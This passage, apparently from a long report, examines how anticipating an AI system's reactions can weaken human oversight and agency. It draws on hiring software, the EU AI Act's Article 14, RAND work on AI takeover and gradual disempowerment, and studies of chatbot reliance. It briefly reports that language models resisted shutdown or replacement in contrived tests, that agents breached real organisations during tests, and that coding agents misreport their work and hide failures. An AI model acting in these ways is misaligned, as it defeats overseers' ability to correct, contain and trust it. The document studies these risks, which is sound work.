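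Expecting correction can also make people careless. Almog and colleagues cite a study of football referees in which inexperienced ones treated real-time feedback as a safety net for their first decisions. An official who cares only about the final outcome may reasonably put in less effort if a reliable machine will correct her mistakes. The risk of embarrassment discourages this, but also gives her a reason to prefer the less embarrassing mistake.

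In tennis that preference did fairly little harm, because players could challenge wrong calls of either kind. Daniel Martin, one of the Hawk-Eye researchers, told Kellogg Insight that final decisions were "way better" with the system than before it, even where the umpires' own calls had got worse. Bail would be different if a machine reviewed only decisions to release. A judge could then avoid being overruled by detaining more people, and those she detained needlessly would not be counted among her mistakes.

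## Can people oversee an AI while anticipating its reactions?

Most laws and company rules on AI assume that a person supervises the machine and steps in when it goes wrong, rather than the reverse, as when Hawk-Eye checks tennis umpires' calls. But supervisors also learn what a system tends to flag, refuse or work around, and they may start making decisions with that in mind. Whether they can still oversee the system depends on what oversight requires them to do.

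Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees an AI effectively only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, meaning that she can change what the system does or the effects of what it does. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option". She also needs epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough to foresee a risk and choose an action that would prevent it. She needs self-control, which someone too bored or exhausted to pay attention lacks. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions software could have power, knowledge and self-control, and use them to reject the people of colour it ranked highly.

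On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add a test based on results, under which oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means to prevent it.

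Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns similar ideas into law. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override that output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely.

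These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include recruitment (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they take effect on 2 August 2028 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). The amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*).

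Article 14 also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to rely automatically on the output a system has produced. That description doesn't fit an overseer who changes her decision in anticipation of an output, because there is no output yet for her to rely on. The general duty of effective oversight might still cover her, but the article doesn't mention the influence of anticipated outputs.

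Anticipating an AI's reactions could weaken oversight even if all the controls still work. Overseers may give up their own judgment because they expect the system to disagree, ask it for less than they need because they expect it to refuse, or hesitate to stop it because they expect it to resist. Only the first of these effects has anything close to direct evidence.

### Giving way before the system objects

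Pre-emptive deference means giving up one's own judgment because one expects the system to disagree, before any disagreement is recorded. One example is the hiring manager who stopped proposing candidates she expected the software to flag. She can still override the software, but she no longer gets to the point of doing so.

An overseer who leaves an AI's output alone may think the software is usually right, or she may want to avoid having to explain herself. Sterz and colleagues expect that accountability will often make overseers more careful, but point out that it can backfire. If an overseer has to file a report after each override and doubts she could justify one, she may let the output stand. This is a hypothesis, but a plausible one, since a good recruiter often can't say exactly why a candidate impressed her.

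Tennis umpires changed their calls once Hawk-Eye could overrule them, which is the best evidence that people change their judgments before a machine responds. But the umpires weren't supervising Hawk-Eye, and they moved towards the less embarrassing mistake rather than towards an answer they disagreed with. The finding makes it more likely that people overseeing an AI defer to it before it responds, but doesn't show that they do.

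Much more research covers how people respond to a system's output than how they anticipate it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review work on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Users who have to approve one step after another stop paying close attention (approval fatigue), and people are more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own (anchoring). Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents weakens the skills needed to supervise them. This makes pre-emptive deference easier to understand, because people who have lost confidence in their own judgment have less reason to start an argument. But approval fatigue and anchoring are both reactions to something the system has already shown, so they are not evidence of anticipation.

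Overseers may feel less responsible for a crash when they have no real choice left. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, analysed data from 274 people who watched a simulated delivery drone make ten short flights, each of which ran into trouble. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose from six actions, but for some of them the software had greyed out two, four or five as unsafe. Those left with a single action felt less responsible for a crash than those who had two, four or six. They also felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. People with two options seemed to feel as responsible as those with six.

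Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in only 44 or 50 of 2,800 decisions (the paper gives both totals). These few rejections don't show that participants were too deferential, because a correct action was always available in the first nine flights and rejecting everything could not resolve the problem. The software also removed the options, whereas a manager who defers in advance removes them herself. The experiment can't show whether she would come to feel as little responsibility as the people with one button, or would feel more because she knows what she gave up.

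### Asking for less

An overseer may also limit her requests to what she expects the system to accept. For example, a hospital's privacy officer might supervise an AI agent that handles patient records. She wants it to list every patient whose file it opened last month. She expects it to refuse on privacy grounds, so she asks only how many files it opened. The agent answers, and the log records one request and no refusals. But she can't tell from the number whether the agent opened files it had no reason to open.

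In this case anticipation weakens epistemic access. A refusal would at least have left a record, and someone could then have changed the agent's settings to give privacy officers the information they need. The officer may also have been wrong to expect a refusal, in which case she went without the list unnecessarily.

There seems to be no direct evidence on how often overseers hold back requests because of how they expect an AI to react. Cen and colleagues report that some users avoided searches because of what a system might infer from them, but these are anecdotes from ordinary users, not overseers. A researcher could assure a random half of a group of overseers that the agent will carry out any authorised request, then compare what the two halves ask for. If the reassured half asked for more, the difference would measure how much the other half had held back.

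### Expecting resistance

In some contrived laboratory tests, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down or replace them. An overseer who has heard about this may hesitate to correct an agent for fear that it will hide what it is doing, or even that it will one day hold the correction against her. Self-control, as Sterz and colleagues use the term, includes the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, so such fear could weaken oversight even if the agent would have stopped at once.

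Surveys about politeness to chatbots may look like evidence of such fear. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports on a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people by its publisher, Future. About 70% were polite to AI, and 12% said they were polite in case of a robot uprising.

Reports of the survey disagree about what a second figure, 18%, measures. Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants* says the 12% is down from 18% in an earlier poll, but Novyny.LIVE's *Afraid of a machine uprising* gives 18% as the share of polite American users who were being cautious. Since 67% of Americans in the survey were polite, 18% of that group is about 12% of all American respondents. The apparent fall may therefore come from confusing a share of polite users with a share of all users.

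It's also unclear how many of the 12% were serious. Tom's Guide describes the answer as tongue-in-cheek, and Scientific American calls the advice to be nice to chatbots before the uprising a running gag. Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* found that a larger share, 39% of 2,000 people, think our past behaviour towards AI will one day be taken into account "somehow". That wording doesn't mention punishment, so someone could agree with it just because companies keep records of conversations.

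Even sincere answers would be weak evidence about oversight, because the reported questions were about manners rather than stopping or correcting a system. Typing "please" takes almost no effort, so a person could do it as insurance against something she considers wildly improbable. Stopping an agent halfway through a task may lose her a day's work, which gives her a reason to hesitate whether or not she fears the agent. Fear might also make people hesitate, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

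### What an override log leaves out

Silent changes of mind matter especially to people who supervise from a distance. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the person who corrects single outputs from the people who review aggregate records and decide whether to retrain or redesign the system. If those records include an override log, it can badly mislead the reviewers.

Suppose a manager decides on 100 job candidates, and software checks each decision and would dispute 20 of them. If she doesn't adapt her decisions to the objections she expects, she enters her own judgment every time. After reading the 20 objections, she keeps her decision in 10 cases and gives way in the other 10. Her judgment therefore settles 90 cases, including the 80 that the software didn't dispute.

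Suppose she has since learned which decisions the software objects to. In 15 of the 20 cases, she enters the decision she expects it to accept instead of her own, and it raises no objection. She keeps her own view in the five cases where she feels surest, and wins four of them. Her judgment now decides 84 cases, but her recorded win rate in disputes has risen from 50% to 80%.

| | Manager doesn't adapt | Manager yields silently | Software improves and she doesn't adapt |
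|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments the software would dispute | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Cases in which she yields silently | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Disputes in the log | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Disputes she wins | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Recorded success rate | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Cases that follow her judgment | 90 | 84 | 99 |

The last column shows that no calculation from the log's totals can distinguish a manager who agrees with the software from one who has stopped arguing with it. If the company improved the software so that it objected to only five of her judgments, and she won four of those disputes, the log would contain the same numbers, but her judgment would settle 99 cases instead of 84.

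The 84 cases aren't necessarily a worse result than the 90, since the software may have been right about some of the candidates. But when she gave way without adapting, she had read its objection and could have learned from it. In the 15 silent cases she could only guess what the objection would be, and nobody had a chance to find out whether her own judgment was better.

The log could also affect later versions of the software. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces degraded oversight. If the company retrains the software on the manager's decisions, the 15 silent cases will enter the data as examples of human agreement.

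### Losing influence together

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that whole societies could suffer a similar loss, with people permanently losing control over their future even if no AI seizes power. Economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions' dependence on people to function matters at least as much. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey him.

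If AI does most of the work, that dependence weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. They also argue that the losses reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. People might still vote and politicians might still sign laws, while relying on AI for advice, as the manager does, about which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

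One step in their argument, which they call anticipatory disinvestment, depends directly on anticipation. When people expect AI to take over a task, firms stop training staff to do it and students stop learning it. Fewer people can then do the task well, which makes AI more likely to take over. The expectation helps to fulfil itself, as in a run on a sound bank. But the students are adapting to what they think AI will be able to do, rather than to how a particular system will respond to them.

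Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with historical comparisons, not measurements of a loss already under way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. A society that noticed the loss might interrupt the progress. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that people may not manage to coordinate, since every firm and country that holds back risks losing to one that doesn't.

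Noticing a loss of human influence would require measuring it. "Gradual Disempowerment" suggests tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Its suggested cultural measure is how much widely consumed content people still create. For politics, it suggests tracking the complexity of legislation and how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

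Most of these measures would miss silent yielding. A count of decisions made mainly by AI would leave out all 15 of the manager's silent cases, because she made and signed those decisions herself. The measure of democratic influence comes closer because it concerns outcomes, but researchers would have to compare those outcomes with what people had wanted before they thought about what an AI would say. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence is an open question.

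In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (RAND, 2026), Moon and Boudreaux try to make the loss of human agency measurable using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, and minimal if removing any one member would end that power. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

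In their model, AI can reduce human agency by replacing people in decisions, joining the groups that decide, or controlling which options reach those groups. In the end state, a single minimal coalition can determine every choice. They recommend setting minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government and military decisions, and regularly checking whether an organisation could still take decisions back from its AI systems.

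These measures can miss the influence that software gains when people anticipate its choices. Suppose Ana, Ben and a piece of software choose between candidates by majority vote. Any two of them form a minimal decisive coalition, so every such coalition includes a person, and Ana and Ben together can outvote the software. But if Ana always votes for the candidate she expects the software to choose, and always guesses right, the software's candidate wins every time, even when Ana and Ben both prefer someone else.

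The voting rules still give three coalitions of two, but in practice the software has become the only minimal coalition and is decisive for every choice, which is the end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model. An auditor would find the voting rules unchanged, and the votes would show only that Ana and the software often agree. The model can describe what has happened only if someone first finds out what Ana would have preferred.

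In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests simpler warning signs, including how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. For the hiring manager, overrides fall from 10 to 4 per 100 cases, which would correctly count as a warning sign. But overrides would fall in the same way if the software improved, and they would rise if calculated as a share of disputes. Boudreaux also worries about options that an AI removes before people see them. In silent yielding, by contrast, the person knows about the option and removes it herself, which makes it slightly easier to study because researchers can ask her what she left out.

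### Why overseers have to predict

Overseers also need to anticipate an AI's behavior in order to control it. An overseer can't prevent a risk she doesn't foresee, and epistemic access, as Sterz and colleagues describe it, includes knowing what effects an intervention would have. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to detect "unexpected performance", which they can do only if they have expectations. A privacy officer who knows that an agent tends to refuse requests for lists of patients can arrange the right permissions before she needs such a list in an emergency.

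It can also be sensible to yield when one expects the system to disagree. If the software was right about 12 of the manager's 15 silent cases, she avoided 12 mistakes and made three by yielding. Someone who argued with the software on principle would never achieve the most demanding form of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe, in which people correct a system's errors but trust it when it works well, so that together they do better than either would alone.

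Two incidents involving AI agents in 2026 support this case. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. The developers seem to have expected their barriers to hold, and therefore underestimated what the models behind them might do. Anticipating the models' behaviour more fully might have prevented both incidents.

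Everyday supervision has a similar weakness, because people can wrongly predict what an AI will do. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues review, experienced developers expect a coding agent to follow its plan, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. But agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour and conceal failures.

The case against predicting an AI's reactions is weak, and overseers should do more of it. But pre-emptive deference can still be harmful, because people can use a good prediction either to act on their own judgment or to avoid acting on it. An engineer who thinks an agent should be stopped, but expects it to resist, may cut its network access first and then shut it down. She may also leave it running and hope for the best. The manager could likewise use her knowledge of the software to prepare a better argument for her candidate,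 or to avoid making one.

Overseers can also expect too little of a system in some ways and too much in others. A developer may assume an agent would never break out of its test environment, yet defer to the agent on every technical question. Telling overseers to ignore how a system might react would therefore make the first problem worse and probably wouldn't fix the second.

### Protecting the overseer's judgment

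Mitchell and colleagues recommend interfaces that slow users down at important points, training in recognising fatigue, and rotation between tasks. These remedies should help people pay attention to what a system produces, but they don't directly address decisions that people change before the system produces anything.

A more promising idea is to record the overseer's judgment first. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing her the AI's output only after she has decided, so that it can't anchor her judgment. They also report that making people think about a case themselves partly reduces anchoring, though it makes them like the system less. Boudreaux similarly lays out his own ideas before he asks an AI model anything.

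But tennis umpires had always made their calls before seeing Hawk-Eye's result, and they still adapted to it. If the manager knows that the company will compare her first judgment with the software's, she can shift that judgment toward the answer she expects from the software. To prevent this, the company would have to hide her first judgment from both the software and her boss, perhaps by sending it to an outside researcher. She would then have less reason to disguise her view, but also less reason to think hard about it. Hiding a random sample of judgments and paying a small reward for sound ones might be a reasonable compromise.

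The company can measure how much the manager anticipates the software's objections, without relying on her honesty, by randomly dividing her cases into three groups. In the first, it tells her that the software will not review her decision. It needs this group because hiding the objections would not stop her from adapting to ones she expects. In the second, it tells her that the software will review her decision but may withhold its objections, and it does withhold them. In the third, it shows her the objections as usual. The company also runs the software privately on every case to see how often her decisions match the software's preference.

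With the numbers in the earlier example, her decisions would match in 80% of cases when she expects no review. When she expects a review but sees no objections, they would match in 95%, because she silently yields in another 15%. Seeing the objections persuades her in one more case per hundred, bringing the total to 96%. Anticipation therefore accounts for 15 of the 16 percentage points by which the software moves her decisions. A manager who didn't adapt would match in 80%, 80% and 90% of cases under the same three conditions, so the design distinguishes two people who could look the same in the log.

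If the software catches serious errors, withholding it makes those cases riskier, and the company would need another person to check them. The estimate will also be too low if the manager has internalised the software's preferences and defers to them even when she knows it won't review the case. Still, these cases would give her regular practice at deciding alone, which may help preserve the skills that Mitchell and colleagues worry about.

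Neither recording nor withholding removes the manager's reasons to yield to the software. If overriding it means extra paperwork and a risk of blame, she will learn to avoid doing so, however well the company measures the result. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override a high-risk system, but it does not cover what their employer may do to them afterwards. A company could fairly require a written explanation for a random sample of all decisions, including those that agree with the software. Overriding would then take no more effort than agreeing, and a manager who agreed too readily would also have to explain herself.

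The company could overdo this protection by rewarding overrides. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs on purpose to feel needed, and rewards would encourage this. It would be better to have assessors judge a sample of decisions on their merits, without knowing which ones the software disputed.

Overseers also need work they find worthwhile. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to contribute something meaningful and to discuss cases with colleagues. Such discussion might give an overseer the confidence to stand by a judgment they would have given up alone.

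A second overseer is less useful if both people are anticipating the same system's output. For some biometric identification systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each of them expects the system to be right, or expects trouble for disagreeing with it, the second check may add no independent judgment. An employer could test for this by occasionally giving a pair a known false match.

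## When does adapting to an AI reduce a person's agency?

The manager who stops proposing candidates she expects the software to flag seems to have handed it part of her decision. That impression rests on a short argument, which would apply to anyone who adapts to an AI. Call it the predetermination argument:

1. What a person chooses depends on the response she expects from the system.
2. The system fixes that response.
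3. Therefore the system partly fixes what she chooses.

The first step is true but incomplete, because the choice also depends on what the person cares about. The applicant to the insurance company switches to the spreadsheet story when

expected gain in her chance × value of an invitation > value of telling the truer story.

In the original example, the comparison was 25 against 20, so she switched. If the truer story had been worth 30 to her, she would have told it, even though she expected the same response from the software.

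The second step fails in her case because the software determines how it will respond, but not how she expects it to respond. Her expectation came from hearsay and was wrong. The people who gave up a dollar in Naito and Shirado's game were also acting on a prediction that no AI had made. The argument goes wrong because in the first step "response" means what the person expects, and in the second it means what the system does.

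A change in an AI system can change people's choices if they learn of it. A change in their beliefs about the system can do the same, even if the system stays as it was. Suppose the applicant hears that the spreadsheet would improve her chances by only 15 points. She values that gain less than telling the truer story, so she now talks about the frightened customer. She chooses differently even though she wants the same things as before. When only the belief has changed, the influence belongs to whoever spread it, perhaps a newspaper or a firm that coaches applicants.

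Adapting to an AI's anticipated responses doesn't in itself reduce a person's agency. A weather forecast changes whether people carry umbrellas without changing what they care about, and we still regard the decision as theirs. To say when adapting does reduce agency, we need a standard for what agency requires, and philosophers have proposed several conflicting ones.

### Four standards

A listener and the hiring manager are useful comparisons with the applicant. The listener skips a song she likes so that the music service won't recommend twenty more like it. The hiring manager still thinks some of the candidates she no longer proposes were the best.

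**Acceptable options.** The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options, and that one tolerable option and several dreadful ones aren't enough. The applicant thinks the customer story has a 40% chance, so she still has two ways to compete for the job. If she thought it had no chance, she would have only one, because an option she believes is hopeless is of little use to her even if she is wrong. For the manager, overriding the software is an acceptable option if she only has to write a paragraph of explanation, but not if she would lose her job.

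**Reflective endorsement.** Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that a person acts of her own free will when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. His best-known counterexample is an unwilling addict, who takes the drug while wishing that his craving did not move him. The applicant wants the job and is content to choose her story for that reason. The manager may be more like the addict if she yields to avoid a dispute and wishes she had more courage.

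John Christman adds that the person must be able to accept the desire after reflecting on how she came to have it. A second manager, who yields cheerfully, meets Frankfurt's condition but may fail this one. If she saw that she had become so agreeable by giving in on two hundred small points, each time to avoid paperwork, she might disown the attitude.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He was concerned with preferences that shrink to fit what seems possible without the person noticing, which he distinguished from deliberate efforts to change one's own desires. The applicant has changed her behaviour but not her preference, since she still thinks the frightened customer makes the better story. The listener knows that she likes the song she skipped. The manager's preference is also unchanged as long as she believes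 in her candidates. If she decided they were weak because she couldn't get them past the software, her preference would have shifted in the way Elster described.

**Freedom from domination.** Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers value liberty understood as "non-domination or independence from arbitrary power", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. On this view, a person is less free if someone else could interfere with her choices at will, even if he never does. Pettit defends this view with what IEET's *Freedom*, an online summary of his work, calls the ingratiation argument. If freedom were only the absence of interference, a prisoner could make himself freer by flattering the warden into leaving him alone. Pettit thinks this is absurd, because having to flatter the warden is part of what is wrong with the prisoner's position.

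Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, finds the same idea in the English Parliament's quarrel with Charles I. In 1642 the king said he would veto a bill giving Parliament control of the militia. Henry Parker and others replied that the king's power to veto bills itself left the nation dependent on his will. A manager whose software could block any appointment would be in a similar position, even if the software had never blocked one.

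Skinner calls a power arbitrary if its holder can interfere with impunity, purely at will, and without having to consider the interests of the people affected. Software has no will, so if anyone dominates the applicant, it is the company, which can reject her without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. A published rule and a right of appeal would reduce that power, and might even leave her freer than she would be with a human recruiter who is accountable to nobody.

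| | Applicant | Music listener | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable options | Keeps them, unless she thinks only one story can succeed | Keeps them | Keeps them if overriding is cheap |
| Reflective endorsement | Endorses her choice | Endorses her choice | Doesn't, if she regrets yielding |
| Preferences shaped by constraint | Preference intact | Preference intact | Intact while she believes in her candidates |
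| Freedom from domination | Less free if she can't appeal or go elsewhere | Free if she can easily switch services | Less free if her employer can punish overrides at will |

The applicant loses something only by the standard of domination. She chose her story for her own reasons, so she exercised agency, but she lacks independence. That matters to agency indirectly, because she has to spend her effort working out what will please the company.

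The standards conflict most over the manager. If she regrets yielding, she fails Frankfurt's test but passes Elster's, because her regret shows that she still wants what she gave up. If she has grown content, she may pass Frankfurt's test and fail Elster's. If an employer's surveys found managers less frustrated with the software each year, the employer couldn't tell from this whether their situation had improved or they had stopped wanting what they couldn't get from it.

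Skinner also notes that dependence limits people's liberty only when they are aware of it. An applicant who doesn't know that an employer uses AI therefore loses no liberty of this kind until somebody tells her. A law requiring employers to disclose their use of AI would then make her less free, unless disclosure came with some way to challenge the result.

### Everybody anticipates somebody

All social life requires people to anticipate others, and doing so can be a skilful use of agency. A barrister opens with the argument she expects the judge to like, and a host seats two old enemies at opposite ends of the table. A listener who gives a thumbs-up to a song he hates, because he has worked out that this will bring him more punk, is also using his agency skilfully. Naito and Shirado, who found that human experts had more influence than an AI in imaginary scenarios, observe that people have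 long organised their behaviour around what families, communities and institutions expect.

The reply refutes the claim that adapting to a machine is a loss in itself. It also suggests that a person who adapts badly because of a rumour may have a stronger complaint than one who adapts well. But it doesn't answer Pettit. A courtier may anticipate the king's moods better than anyone, but he needs that skill because he is at the king's mercy.

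Anticipating a machine may not be like anticipating a person. A barrister anticipating a judge's ruling can read the judge's earlier decisions, and her client can appeal. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, notably in *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015), argues that people surrounded by predictive machines need equivalents of both advantages. They need to be able to foresee how the machines will anticipate them and to contest those predictions.

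It can be hard for people to foresee how an AI will respond to them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company whose assessment system many large employers have used. Applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as trust, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 of the employer's current staff play from how random people in its database play. The best way to play therefore depends on how the current staff happen to play, which an applicant can't work out by thinking about the job.

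Her guess can also affect later applications, because the system stores her results and reuses them if she applies for another pymetrics-screened position within 330 days. Suppose she plays boldly because she expects that to help her get a sales job. If she applies for an accounting job six months later, the model for that job will score the same bold play.

Hildebrandt's two demands, that people can foresee a decision and that they can contest it, protect against different harms. An applicant with a tremor may foresee that a hiring game rewards fast clicking but be unable to click faster, so she needs to be able to contest the result. An applicant who can contest a rejection but couldn't have foreseen it has already lost time and perhaps the vacancy. However, applicants can exploit a rule they understand, and an employer may then tighten it.

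People can be at least as opaque as machines, because nobody can rerun a recruiter's judgment on a slightly different applicant. Bommasani and colleagues, however, reran the pymetrics models to find out how each applicant would have fared at every position. In principle, a company could let applicants experiment in the same way before their scores counted. So some of the opacity that worries Hildebrandt comes from what companies choose not to reveal.

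### When there is nowhere else to go

The listener can leave a music service if she dislikes its recommendations. Going elsewhere protects an applicant much less in an algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers use the same algorithm or similar ones. If every insurer screens with the same software, an applicant can't escape a bad score, or a mistaken belief about what earns a good one, by applying to another insurer.

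The best-known theorem on the subject concerns a different harm, a drop in the overall quality of hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or use an algorithm available to both. They proved that, under two fairly natural conditions on ranking errors, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters and that both firms will adopt, even though they would hire better people overall without it.

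Suppose, with invented numbers, that three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each recruiter ranks them correctly 60% of the time and in random order otherwise. The algorithm gets the order right 63% of the time and is otherwise random too. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, who are worth 15 together when the order is right and 10 on average when it is random:

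0.63 × 15 + 0.37 × 10 = 13.15.

If both firms use their own recruiters, the one that hires first gets the best candidate about 73.3% of the time and each of the others about 13.3% of the time. After the second firm has chosen, the two hires are worth 14, 13 or 9 on average, depending on whether the first firm took the best, middle or worst candidate:

0.733 × 14 + 0.133 × 13 + 0.133 × 9 ≈ 13.20.

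The recruiters do slightly better together because their mistakes are independent, so the second can choose a strong candidate the first overlooked. Yet each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it.

The loss is tiny in this example, and later work suggests that it is often limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in one model of hiring and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that firms lose only modestly from having the option to share a technology, and that a shared system combining many algorithms could do better than separate ones. These are good replies to a worry about the average quality of hires, but they don't help an applicant who depends on a single system, however accurate it is. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention that applicants might be locked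 out of the market, but as a separate concern that their theorem doesn't address.

Bommasani and colleagues provide the first large-scale evidence on lockout. Their data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a recommendation to reject from all ten, which is more than chance would predict. For a rough comparison, ten independent applications that each faced the average rejection rate of 41.8% would all fail about once in 6,000 attempts. (That figure ignores differences between positions, some of which are much harder to get.)

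Most of the employers weren't using the same model, although 42 models screened applicants for more than one company. But all of the employers could use the same set of game results for an applicant. She may also have been a poor match for the kind of job she kept applying for. Bommasani and colleagues contrast their data with an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to large American firms, whose rejections looked statistically independent. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because the researchers wrote those applications and real applicants differ from one another much more.

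Every applicant in the simulation would also have received a recommendation from at least one pymetrics model if she had applied everywhere, so monoculture alone didn't shut anyone out. But to push the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, applicants would have to send 25 applications, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The simulation doesn't show how applicants played the games or what they thought the games rewarded, but it does show why such beliefs matter more in a monoculture, where one wrong guess can make someone miss out on several jobs.

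### Losing agency by relying on an AI

Several recent works describe people losing agency to AI systems meant to help them. Most of these works concern people who rely on what a system has already said, so they aren't evidence about how people adapt to responses they anticipate.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI that does what its user intends can still be unsafe, because it may also change what the user intends. They define agency in terms of a person's future options, which is close to Raz's standard, and illustrate the danger with a simulation. In it, a person repeatedly chooses between four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. The value she puts on each drifts at random, and over 10,000 steps she keeps choosing all four. They then add an AI that recommends whichever action it estimates she values most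 and slightly raises the value she puts on it. Each nudge is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but she ends up choosing a single action nearly all the time.

Such a small push can matter because random influences largely cancel out. After 10,000 equal steps, each randomly forwards or backwards, a person will typically be about 100 steps from where she started. A steady push of 1/200 of a step each time would move her 50 steps. In the simulation, the push also favours whichever action is already ahead.

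The result depends on assuming that a recommendation makes people value an action more, and the simulation can't show how often that happens. Whether the simulated person loses agency also depends on the standard used. She collects more reward with the AI than without it, so she might well endorse the result even though she has fewer options she would seriously consider. She holds no beliefs about how the AI will respond, so the simulation models reliance rather than anticipation. The AI also changes what she wants, whereas the job applicant wanted the same things throughout.

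*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) is about rare, life-changing choices. Following the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, Ji distinguishes opting, in which a person confronts such a choice as her own, from drifting, in which she becomes committed through small steps without recognising it. Ji's "illusion of opting" occurs when an AI preserves the appearance of a meaningful choice but weakens the person's capacity to make one. In the opening example, a security guard in Guangdong shows his poems to a chatbot and relies on what it tells him. It promises him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and sends him to meet an agent who doesn't exist.

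Ji comes closer to describing anticipation in discussing institutions that turn merit into a score and opportunity into a threshold. People then see some futures as realistic and others as not worth attempting, perhaps before any system has assessed them. The paper is conceptual and offers no data on how common this is. But the idea of drift is useful because the four standards miss gradual change when we apply them to one choice at a time. An applicant who tells one story about spreadsheets can tell a different story next week. But if she chooses courses, jobs and eventually a profession by what she thinks software will reward, she may give up working with people without ever deciding to.

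*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) has the largest body of evidence. The researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 5,600 (0.018%) showed signs that the user had acted against her own values. The researchers think the rates of actual harm are probably higher than measured, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so.

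The figures mostly concern delegation, as when users sent romantic messages that Claude had written for them. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Yet in a separate set of rated conversations, users gave above-average approval to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A thumbs-up right after a conversation is therefore poor evidence of the reflective endorsement that Frankfurt and Christman meant.

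Sharma and colleagues barely address anticipation. They suggest that users who become attached to an AI might put pleasing it ahead of their own interests, but they don't measure this. They also found that some users treated Claude as a master and asked its permission for everyday decisions. This looks like Pettit's courting of power, although these users waited for an answer instead of acting on a guess. Transcripts, like override logs, don't record what people decided not to ask.
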